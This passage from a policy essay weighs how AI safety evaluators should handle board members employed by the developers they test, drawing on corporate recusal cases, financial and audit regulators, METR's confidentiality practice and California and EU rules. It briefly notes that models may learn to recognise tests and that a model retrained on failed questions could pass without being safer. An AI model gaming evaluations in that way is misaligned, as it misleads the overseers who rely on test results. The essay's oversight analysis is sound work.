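Even this recusal had gaps. Shortly before the January meeting, Ellison told Oracle's co-chief executive, Safra Catz, that "the time is now" to buy NetSuite. Later that month NetSuite's co-founder, Evan Goldberg, who was worried about losing his independence, phoned Ellison. Ellison assured him that he would report directly to Ellison or to Oracle's other chief executive. Ellison did not tell the board or the committee about the call. He did not receive the committee's recusal rules until late May, four months after he had first left the room and several days after the committee had decided it was time to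 make an offer.

The trial judge ruled for Ellison in 2023, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment in January 2025. It agreed that Ellison had not controlled Oracle or the purchase, and that the plans for NetSuite he allegedly withheld were not important to the committee's work. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle’s NetSuite Purchase Win Looks Safe at Delaware High Court* (2024) quotes the trial judge's view that Ellison's detachment was "exactly what this court has instructed conflicted fiduciaries to do". A fiduciary has a legal duty to put another's interests first, as directors do for their company.

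### What the two rulings establish

One court asked whether the deal was fair to Tesla, and the other asked whether Ellison had controlled Oracle or the purchase. Neither asked whether the company would have made the same decision if the founder had never been on its board. That is the test of an effective recusal, because a board member can influence a decision without controlling it or making it unfair.

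Musk's recusal probably did not work. He brought the purchase to the board three times in four months. If he hadn't, Tesla might well not have bought SolarCity that year, although the directors had already talked in 2015 about buying a solar company. Ellison's case is less clear. Oracle's managers already kept a file on NetSuite as a possible purchase, but his remark to Catz may have helped bring the idea to the board that January.

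Musk's victory is therefore poor support for a partial recusal. He won largely because the price was fair, which the judge could check against several valuations, the market price and expert evidence. A finding about an AI model has no price to check in this way. If A's employee persuaded the evaluator's staff to soften their wording, nobody could use such a comparison to show afterwards that the softer version was right. An evaluator has to rely on its procedure much more than Tesla did.

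The Oracle case is better evidence for strict recusal. *Chancery Court Finds for Oracle Founder and CEO in Post-Trial Decision* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) draws the lesson that isolating a powerful shareholder from a decision can lead a court to find that he did not control it. A later article on the same site, *Delaware Supreme Court Reaffirms High Bar for Proving Control by a Minority Stockholder*, suggests that an independent committee may be enough for courts to defer to the directors' judgement. But the courts did not test each safeguard separately, so the case can't show which of them mattered.

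Strict recusal did not protect Oracle from a long lawsuit either. Slights thought Tesla's directors could probably have avoided a trial by following better procedures. Oracle followed most of the procedures he had in mind, but its case still ran from 2017 to 2025, including ten days of trial.

### A procedure for full recusal

The table applies these lessons, and the rules of nonprofits and public bodies, to the finding on A's model. The last column gives the basis for each step and marks as "Inference" anything that goes beyond the named law, policy or author.

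| Step | Influence it blocks | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recusal begins when anyone first suggests testing A's model | Early lobbying, such as Ellison's remark to Catz | She may be out for months, even if the test never happens | Inference from the Tesla and Oracle cases |
| 2. Someone else decides whether she has a conflict | Her own view of what concerns A | Friction between colleagues, or a lawyer's fee in doubtful cases | IRS sample policy; using an outside lawyer is an inference |
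| 3. She receives no papers | Arguments tailored to the draft finding | Separate files, and one fewer person to spot mistakes | OECD guidelines |
| 4. She has no part in the agenda | Control over timing, order and options | Another member must take over any role she has as chair or on a committee | Inference from Romer and Rosenthal, and from Levine and Plott |
| 5. She has no contact about the matter with members, staff or advisers | Private persuasion | Awkward to follow and hard to enforce | Slights on advisers; New York law on "improper" influence; a complete ban is an inference |
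| 6. A committee of disinterested members decides, with its own technical adviser | Reliance on A's explanations | The adviser's fee and the members' time | Slights on the committee; Oracle's practice on the adviser |
| 7. She answers factual questions in writing, and only if the committee asks | Uninvited argument | Slower answers, and silence about errors nobody asks about | Slights and New York law on answering requests; putting answers in writing is an inference |
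| 8. The minutes record her absence and any contact | Exceptions that nobody remembers later | A little staff time | IRS sample policy on attendance; recording contact is an inference |
| 9. The evaluator publishes a log of recusals | Exceptions that outsiders never hear about | It may reveal which models the evaluator is testing | Heart associations, which list recusals in each guideline; a running log is an inference |

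The first step is easy to miss because nobody may notice when a casual suggestion becomes a plan. The evaluator could avoid this problem by recusing her from everything about A's models on the day she joins. Somebody would then have to judge only the doubtful cases, such as a rule that happens to affect A more than other developers. Tesla's board recused Musk but never discussed his brother, so whoever judges these cases should go through every member's ties each time instead of waiting for members to raise them.

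The ban on contact also has to apply to the people she might contact. Denholm knew that Musk joined some of the daily calls with Evercore, but not that he also spoke to the bankers privately. Evercore's lead banker thought the calls were the board's idea. If everyone working on the purchase had received the same written rules at the start, the banker might have checked with Denholm before phoning Musk. The evaluator would need to tell its staff and outside adviser who is recused, and ask them to report any approach, even a friendly one.

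Tesla's board did handle one question to Musk fairly well. While considering a lower offer, the directors wondered whether Tesla could buy only some of SolarCity's technology, so they phoned Musk to ask about the technology and did not discuss the price with him. The evaluator's committee could similarly ask A's employee which version of a model A released in March, since it can check her answer. It should not ask her whether the safety threshold is reasonable, because that would invite her to argue A's case.

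Written questions could still fail to reveal an error that only she would notice. But A can point out mistakes through the same channel as any other developer. The evaluator could send A's testing team a description of the test setup, without the result, and ask for corrections by a fixed date. The committee would get most of the benefit of her knowledge, and everyone would know that the comments came from A.

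### Keeping the evaluator's findings from the employer

A recused employee must not carry the evaluator's information back to her employer either. Musk told Rive in July 2016 that Tesla's board would not authorise the loan SolarCity wanted. Because Evercore called him early, Musk, who was also SolarCity's chairman, learned of the advice to lower the offer before Tesla's board did.

If developer A learned in April that the evaluator planned to publish its model's failure in June, A could release the model earlier or prepare a campaign against the finding. A could also train the model on the questions it had failed. The model might then pass a retest without being any safer, and the evaluator would have to write new questions. The barrier also has to cover developer B's results and the private test questions.

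Withholding the papers also protects the employee, because she can't be torn between two duties over a report she has never seen. Musk knew about SolarCity's cash problems but did not tell Tesla's other directors. According to Slights, this was probably because he had learned of the problems as a SolarCity director. A's employee could face the same difficulty in reverse. If she read that A's model had a dangerous fault, she might feel obliged to warn her employer, even though she had promised the evaluator to keep its findings confidential.

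METR, an evaluator, restricts information even among its own staff, according to its February 2026 account of its confidentiality measures. At the most restricted of its six levels, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, what it can do and when the evaluation will take place. They call the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and its developer the "playful-panda lab", even when both people in the conversation know which developer it is. Only these researchers can generate and read the model's answers. METR also makes a separate copy of its code for each evaluation, which only the people working on that evaluation can open.

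Other measures deal with ordinary carelessness. METR puts the confidentiality level at the start of document names and chat channels, and documents can't leave the organisation unless someone has marked them for sharing. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR warns them about meeting titles on the screen outside a room. It also keeps a log of slips and near-misses to learn from them.

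An evaluator could apply the same restrictions to its board by treating A's employee as someone who isn't assigned to any project involving A's or a rival's model. Blocking her access to the project files is much safer than asking her not to open them. Codenames would hide less from her than from a stranger, because she knows A's release schedule and could probably guess which model arrived for testing in March.

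The public log of recusals could leak information. METR tells its staff that even confirming they lack access to a model can reveal something. If the evaluator's log showed in March that A's employee had withdrawn from a new matter, A's competitors might guess that A had a model nearly ready. The evaluator could keep the entry private until it publishes the finding or A releases the model, whichever comes first. It would need another deadline for tests that lead to neither a published finding nor a release.

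The employee could also sign a promise not to pass on what she learns and to report any accidental disclosure. A could promise not to ask her what she learned or let her silence affect her pay. A's promise would be hard to check, but she could cite it if her manager asked how the test was going.

### What no procedure can reach

After an employee recuses herself, her colleagues will still know her and may like her. Tesla's board shows how strong such ties can be after one person withdraws. One director, Brad Buss, got about 45% of his wealth from his relationship with Musk and Musk's companies. Another, Ira Ehrenpreis, acknowledged that Musk had significantly influenced his career. Both took part in the decision. The directors testified that they had considered only Tesla's interests. Slights believed them, but left open whether honest testimony could outweigh ties that would normally count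 as conflicts.

The evaluator can choose committee members who have never worked with A's employee and do not hope to work for A, but it can't stop them from guessing what she wants. Ellison had long told "anyone who would listen" that Oracle should buy NetSuite, so Oracle's committee almost certainly knew what he wanted when he left the room. Its members were still willing to walk away from the deal, which suggests that people can resist this kind of pressure when they have their own advisers and clear authority to refuse.

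Earlier influence on the evaluator's methods is harder to undo. If A's employee cast the deciding vote last year to relax the staff's proposed limit for dangerous requests, A's model may pass because of that vote, even if she stays out of this year's decision entirely. If the minutes record the original proposal, the committee could ask its adviser whether the result would change under that limit, and publish both results if they differ. The committee could not do this for a test that the evaluator never developed because she had informally questioned its value two years before.

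The procedure also depends on people reporting contact that they could easily hide. The committee can restrict a recused employee's access to files, but it can't tell whether she phoned one of its members. Oracle's committee did not know about Ellison's call with Goldberg. The details emerged only through years of litigation, which few evaluators will face.

### Would this work on a small board?

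Full recusal leaves a small board with as many people to decide as abstention does, so a shortage of members is not a reason to prefer abstention. Eight members of the evaluator's board vote on the finding whether A's employee gives up only her vote or also the papers and private conversations. With full recusal, the board loses her knowledge, though A's testing team can supply part of it, and takes on some administrative work.

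The objection is stronger on a board of five where one member works for A and another for B. If both withdraw from a verdict on A's model, three people remain, and a board with a quorum of four could not decide. If its rules allow, the board could delegate such verdicts to a standing committee of those three, with a quorum of two. If one of them were ill, the other two could split, so the committee would need to settle in advance whether a tie means publication.

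Slights's suggestion of a committee of one is a last resort for an evaluator. Denholm led Tesla's negotiations well, but she spent hundreds of hours on them and had a team of ten bankers helping her. A single volunteer with no adviser would probably have to accept whatever the staff or A told her. Anyone who wanted to influence the finding would also have only one person to persuade, so the ban on private contact would matter even more.

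Money is likely to be a bigger problem than the number of members. Members have to read the test report whether or not they sit on a special committee, so most of the extra cost comes from the adviser. If an adviser spends five days on each finding, two findings a year on A's models would take ten days. If the evaluator also treats five verdicts on other developers' models as conflicts for A's employee, the total rises to 35 days. An evaluator that can't afford this could ask an engineer from another research organisation to review only the findings that A disputes.

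The ban on contact may be the hardest rule for a small organisation to follow. In an office of six people, A's employee may learn from how tired everyone looks that a test has gone badly. The evaluator could hold its board meetings elsewhere and keep her out of the office while it tests A's model, which is tolerable for a few weeks a year. But if it tests A's models most of the time, she could hardly ever come in.

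The other steps take very little effort. Any board can restrict a folder, pass the chair's duties to someone else, put questions in writing and record who was absent. If even these steps are too burdensome because a member's employer comes up at nearly every meeting, the problem is that an employee of that developer holds the seat, and a stricter recusal won't solve it.

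## When should a developer's employee have no vote or no seat?

A developer's employee should not sit on a body that regularly judges her employer's models or those of its competitors, because the body can get most of what she offers without giving her a seat. The case for seating her is better on a body that only writes general guidance, because developers can ignore such guidance and may be more willing to follow it if their own staff helped write it. Other industries have tried arrangements between a full seat and none, such as a seat without a vote or a limit on the industry's share of seats.

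### What does she bring to the board?

Few people understand how the most capable AI models behave under testing, and many of those people work for developers. A developer's employee might notice that a test is useless because models have learned to recognise it. Giving that employee a seat, rather than just inviting them to answer questions, lets them point out mistakes that nobody thought to ask about.

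The board needs someone with her skills, but that person doesn't have to work for A. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, lists dozens of signatories from universities and research organisations, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some would have neither the time nor the practical experience to review a test report, but the list suggests that an evaluator looking for one expert board member has people to ask outside the developers.

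The employee also knows things about A's models that outsiders don't. Joining the board doesn't free her to share them, because she still owes A confidentiality. The evaluator can instead get access through a contract with A. In November 2026 Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, agreed to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms thezvi quotes, they can talk to OpenAI's researchers, but Apollo can publish what they learn from those talks only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

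These terms leave OpenAI with much control, but readers can at least learn when it has refused. If A's employee mentions the same kind of fact to colleagues before a board meeting, readers won't know that it came from A or whether anyone checked it.

Employees may also be afraid to act as witnesses. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had breached its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reproduces a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

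A board seat would do little to protect an employee from such pressure, and it would show everyone at A who was talking to the evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have candid one-to-one conversations with a developer's staff. An engineer who speaks to an evaluator privately, as one of twenty interviewees, is probably safer than one listed on the evaluator's website as a board member.

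Developers' willingness to comply is harder to secure through interviews. Developer A may be more inclined to delay a release if one of its own people took part in the decision. Meta's Oversight Board, whose members are outside experts, offers some evidence on whether a company will comply when its own people don't take part. Meta agreed in advance to obey the Board's rulings on individual posts. It can reject the Board's wider recommendations, but Yoshino and Lemos, who are members, report that it has wholly or partly adopted about 75% of more than 300. The count is the Board's own, and it doesn't separate important recommendations from easy ones.

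Meta has also made a major decision without consulting the Board. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its fact-checking programmes and weaken its moderation standards, changes that the Board's co-chair called a surprise. A Meta employee on the Board might not have known about them either. According to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly consulted only a "handful" of people at the company.

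A developer's advance promise to comply may therefore achieve more than a seat, but few companies seem eager to make such a promise. When the Oversight Board published its first research on AI models, no company other than Meta had publicly shown interest in working with it, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. A body that has no power over developers and no promises from them might reasonably offer them seats to get their attention.

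### Microsoft's seat without a vote

An employee with a non-voting seat can't vote on anything, including matters where it is hard to tell whether she has a conflict, such as developer B's model or a pass mark that happens to suit A. But she can still attend, speak and read the papers, so when the board considers A's own model she has much more influence than she would under full recusal, unless the board also sends her out.

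Microsoft briefly had a non-voting observer on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business. In November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman with almost no warning to Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. Altman returned within days, and OpenAI then gave Microsoft the observer seat. Microsoft gave it up in July 2024, saying that the new board had made significant progress and the role was no longer necessary.

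Competition authorities in Britain, the European Union and the United States had begun to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. One of their concerns was how much influence Microsoft had over a company that was becoming its competitor. In January 2025 the US agencies argued, in a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the legal ban on competitors sharing directors could also apply to board observers. The British authority closed its inquiry in March 2025 after finding that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy but did not control it.

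OpenAI's board meets in private, so outsiders can't tell whether the observer changed any decision. The case still shows why regulators look beyond votes. The evaluator's board could withhold every confidential paper from an observer employed by A and ask her to leave for every verdict, but she could then do little more than attend the remaining items.

### Bankers on the boards of their supervisors

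The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has twelve regional Reserve Banks, whose staff supervise many commercial banks. Each Reserve Bank has nine directors. Local member banks elect three "Class A" directors to represent them and three "Class B" directors to represent the public. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors appoints three "Class C" directors, who also represent the public.

All nine directors used to choose the Reserve Bank's president, so bankers helped to appoint the person in charge of the staff who examined their banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 took this vote away from Class A directors. The other six directors now choose the president, subject to the Board of Governors' approval. The bankers keep their seats and can still share what they know about the local economy.

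The banks still have some influence over the choice, because they elect three of the six directors who make it. Similarly, an evaluator could stop A's employee from voting on its next director but leave developers with some influence over the choice by letting them nominate the people who do vote.

In October 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on how the Reserve Banks handled directors' conflicts of interest. It identified at least 18 current and former directors with ties to institutions that had used the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programmes during the financial crisis. These ties could look like conflicts of interest, though they did not show that any director had steered a loan. The GAO recommended clearer rules on waivers and on directors' role in supervision, and recommended that the Reserve Banks publish their ethics policies.

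One case it described was that of Stephen Friedman, who chaired the board of the New York Reserve Bank as a Class C director, a role meant to represent the public. He also sat on the board of Goldman Sachs and owned its shares. These ties broke the rules from September 2008, when Goldman changed its legal status and came under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The Reserve Bank asked for a waiver, and Friedman bought more Goldman shares before it had an answer. He resigned in May 2009.

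The evaluator could copy the 2010 reform by barring A's employee from choosing its chair, executive director and head of testing. This would cover appointments that case-by-case recusal tends to miss. Friedman's case suggests that the board should also recheck its independent members whenever their employers or investments change, since a professor's start-up might become a developer halfway through her term.

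### A minority of the seats

FINRA, the organisation through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself, can fine firms or expel them. Brokerage firms elect seven of its industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-sized firm and three from large ones. Its bylaws require governors who represent the public to outnumber those from the industry. FINRA has had a rule of this kind since it began in 2007, so its record can't show how an industry majority would have acted.

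Capping the number of developers' employees on a board gives less protection than it may seem to. The table shows what happens on a nine-member board if they all vote the same way and nobody withdraws.

| Developers' employees | Other votes needed to clear a model they favour | Other votes needed to publish a failure they oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| 2 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
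| 4 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A board with four employees still has an independent majority, but the employees need only one independent member's support to clear a model or block the publication of a failure.

FINRA has less of this problem because it oversees more than 3,000 firms, so a governor from one of them will seldom have to judge her own employer. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. If four of them had employees on the evaluator's board, nearly every verdict would be about a company that employs one of those members and competes with the employers of the other three. A minority cap might suit a body such as the Partnership on AI, which publishes guidance, but an evaluator would also need recusal, which would leave it short of voters.

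### No current employees

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. Congress created it in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, turned out to have missed or ignored a huge fraud. The PCAOB's five members work full time, and none may take payments from an accounting firm except fixed ones such as a pension.

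Congress still wanted accountants on the board, so it required that exactly two of the five members be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of them is the chair, she must have been out of practice for at least five years. The board therefore gets its industry expertise from people who have left the industry. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Senate dropped that provision.

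The electricity industry has a broader version of the rule. Companies that own both power plants and transmission lines have a reason to give their own plants better access to the grid. In 1999, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 2000, which encouraged these companies to hand control of their lines to regional operators. The operators must be independent of "market participants", and their employees and independent directors may not have a financial interest in any market participant. Because the ban covers every participant, nobody has to work out whether a decision about one power company helps another.

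Power companies still have influence over PJM, the largest US grid operator. They belong to committees that discuss its rules, and PJM's members elect its board. In 2025 the members voted out two directors, including the chair. A director who wants to be re-elected therefore has a reason to consider the members' wishes, even if she owns no shares in any of them. An evaluator that copied FERC's rule should also keep developers out of the process that appoints and removes its board.

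### Rules and proposals for AI

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on 18 September 2026 with over 100 signatories, and Transluce's *Governance* page later put the number at more than 200. Under the letter's minimum conditions, embedded evaluators should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", do other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings.

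The condition doesn't define "governed", and one employee on a board of nine would probably not count. It therefore has much the same gap as the Forum's AEF-1 standard. The Forum could close that gap by adding that no current employee of a frontier developer may sit on an evaluator's board.

The condition about other business is easier to apply. Accenture's work as Anthropic's embedded evaluator appears to break it, because the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The rule seems sensible, but the letter isn't binding, and several signatories have their own interest in the rule because they lead evaluators that could lose work to firms like Accenture.

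The European Union goes further for the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act. The panel can warn the European Commission's AI Office about a model that may pose a serious risk, and implementing rules from March 2025 allow it up to 60 experts. Article 68 of the Act requires these experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. They must also publicly declare their interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to manage conflicts.

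An employee of Google DeepMind could not meet that condition, although one sits on the United Nations' scientific panel. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise the panel for naming its donors without stating how much they gave or on what conditions, and for not publishing its members' individual interests. They add that these omissions are not evidence of capture. Public declarations of interests would at least let readers check for ties relevant to a particular finding.

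California passed two laws on outside checks in September 2026. One requires anyone conducting certain AI audits from 2029 to be on a state register, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. They must also turn down an audit if they have a financial, business, employment "or other interest or relationship" that one would reasonably expect to impair their independence.

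That last clause is broad enough to cover an evaluator with A's employee on its board, although the summary doesn't mention board members. The state agency that runs the register can investigate violations, remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants and accounting firms that meet certain requirements can be exempt from the independence standards.

The second law concerns "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI models. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set up a way to select and regulate them by January 2028. An early version would have required the attorney general to adopt conflict-of-interest rules for the organisations it proposed at the time. The summary of the final law mentions no such rules. In its analysis of an earlier version, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer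 Protection defines a verification organisation as a kind of AI auditor. If the final law does the same, AB 1405's standards would apply to these organisations too.

The agency must also convene working groups to hear from interested parties about standards and criteria. Developers will presumably want to take part, and they may have useful advice about which rules are practical. That advice is easier to weigh if the agency publishes it than if a developer's employee gives it privately as a member of the body making the decision.

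Yoshino and Lemos, who are members of Meta's Oversight Board, have proposed another set of conditions, mostly about the company's power over its overseers. They want AI companies to set up bodies with irrevocable funding and control over their own membership. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. They criticise the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints a majority of Anthropic's directors, because its trustees serve for only one year and shareholders can override it using powers that are poorly understood. They also cite their colleague Suzanne Nossel's objection that Anthropic's published "constitution" for its Claude models has no enforcement mechanism.

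A fixed term would protect a developer's employee much less than it protects a professor. The developer could not remove her from the evaluator's board, but it could dismiss her from her job or pass her over for promotion.

### Selling shares, taking leave and waiting

A board could try to remove an employee's conflict of interest, and keep her as a member, by having her sell her equity in the developer. She would still draw a salary from it, however, and the sale may be slow. Koivula and Tlaie point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that people who come from AI companies often can't cash out their equity until after a certain period.

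Leave of absence deals with more of the problem. If A's employee takes two years of unpaid leave to serve on the board, her manager can't give her instructions or ask how a test is going. But she expects to return, and the people she may annoy will decide what job she returns to. Leave therefore protects her independence less as her return approaches. A board that accepted someone on leave would be wise to keep her out of decisions about A anyway, so the board would gain little compared with appointing someone who has resigned.

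Some people resolve a conflict of interest by giving up the oversight role rather than the other job. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that two early trustees did this. Jason Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at a US government institute. Each departure removed the conflict at once, so nobody had to decide which agenda items it affected.

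Waiting periods apply before or after someone serves. Suppose an engineer leaves developer A on 1 March and joins the evaluator the next day. She no longer gets a salary from A, but she may be judging a model she helped to build. A waiting period before she can evaluate A's models addresses this. If she hopes to return to A, she also has a reason to judge its models leniently, and a waiting period before she can take another job there addresses that.

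An earlier version of California's AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill's final summary contains neither period. Under the final law, an auditor could apparently start job talks with a company days after finishing its audit, as long as she had not sought the job earlier.

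It would be hard to prove that she hadn't thought about the job before Monday. A 12-month gap makes the prospect less tempting and is easier to check, because employment dates are recorded. But it restricts where people can work. The clause in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* first sets aside part of the state's business code, which generally voids agreements that stop people from taking a job. Evaluators would find it harder to recruit if their staff had to avoid most major developers for a year after leaving.

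The enacted rule still requires more than disclosure. If this law had covered METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator in job talks with Anthropic would have had to end the talks or leave the assessment.

Waiting periods also make confidential knowledge less valuable, because it goes out of date. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB's inspection staff, and he brought confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. People still at the PCAOB, at least one of whom was looking for a job at KPMG, later leaked more lists. The lists let KPMG review those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in training exams. A one-year waiting period might have made Sweet's first lists useless, but it would not have stopped the later leaks.

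### Does exclusion only move the influence elsewhere?

KPMG got its information without an employee on the PCAOB's board. Critics of AI evaluators argue more broadly that developers without seats may still influence an evaluator through its funding, its access to their models or the former employees it hires.

Bak-Coleman cites Page Hedley, who runs an organisation called Guidelight, as one example of the network linking AI companies, charities and evaluators. Hedley was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, and later held posts at a university research centre and at a charity that funds AI work. Bak-Coleman asks whether readers would trust an environmental assessor in a similar network built around BP and Shell, and thinks they would not be reassured to hear that some people in the network had sold their shares. He doesn't claim that Hedley is biased.

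Access can be valuable even without payment. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR presumably could not have done the same work if OpenAI had refused, and it would know this even without an OpenAI employee on its board.

Funders can also threaten to stop paying. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that Meta considered ending its support for the Oversight Board before committing another $13 million, enough to keep the Board running until at least 2028. The Board nevertheless included one of Meta's models in a critical study of ten models, and stated that Meta had no role in the research. This is mildly encouraging, though the study criticised the industry's models as a group, which is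 less awkward for the Board than singling out its funder.

A ban on employees doesn't make an evaluator independent, but this objection would be a good argument against the ban only if other forms of influence fully replaced a seat, which seems unlikely. A company that lends computing credits doesn't automatically receive the board's papers, and it can't vote or object when someone drafts a strict threshold. A former employee may still like A, but A no longer pays her. To regain what a board member has, the company would need someone inside the evaluator to leak documents or argue its case, which is riskier than having an employee on the board who can read the papers and argue openly.

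Evaluators can also limit the other forms of influence. The research nonprofit FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it caps income from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its annual revenue. Under such a cap, an evaluator with annual revenue of $5 million could accept $500,000 from developers and could keep operating if they all withdrew. But a cap on revenue might not cover free computing credits, so the evaluator would need to publish their value separately or include them in the limit.

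Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund for assessments. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they estimated this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. A developer could then no longer punish an assessor for a harsh finding by hiring a more lenient one next time. Assessors would also rotate after a set period, so that none works with the same developer for too long.

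The fund would still depend on money from the industry as a whole, and someone would have to appoint its board. Developers' employees on that board could favour assessors who were lenient with all developers. The ban on current employees would therefore be at least as important on the fund's board as at an individual evaluator.

LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favours requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that assessed a model too generously could lose a great deal of its own money. Koivula and Tlaie also see a role for insurers, but warn that AI harms are harder to insure than car accidents because they could be global in scale. An insurer might also care little about harms that nobody could sue its client for.

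Former employees are the most difficult group to deal with because evaluators need their skills. If they waited a year before judging their old employer's models, and a public record listed their past jobs and remaining shares, evaluators could still use most of their expertise. During that year, an engineer who had just left developer A could still test developer B's model if she had sold her shares in A and did not hope to return.
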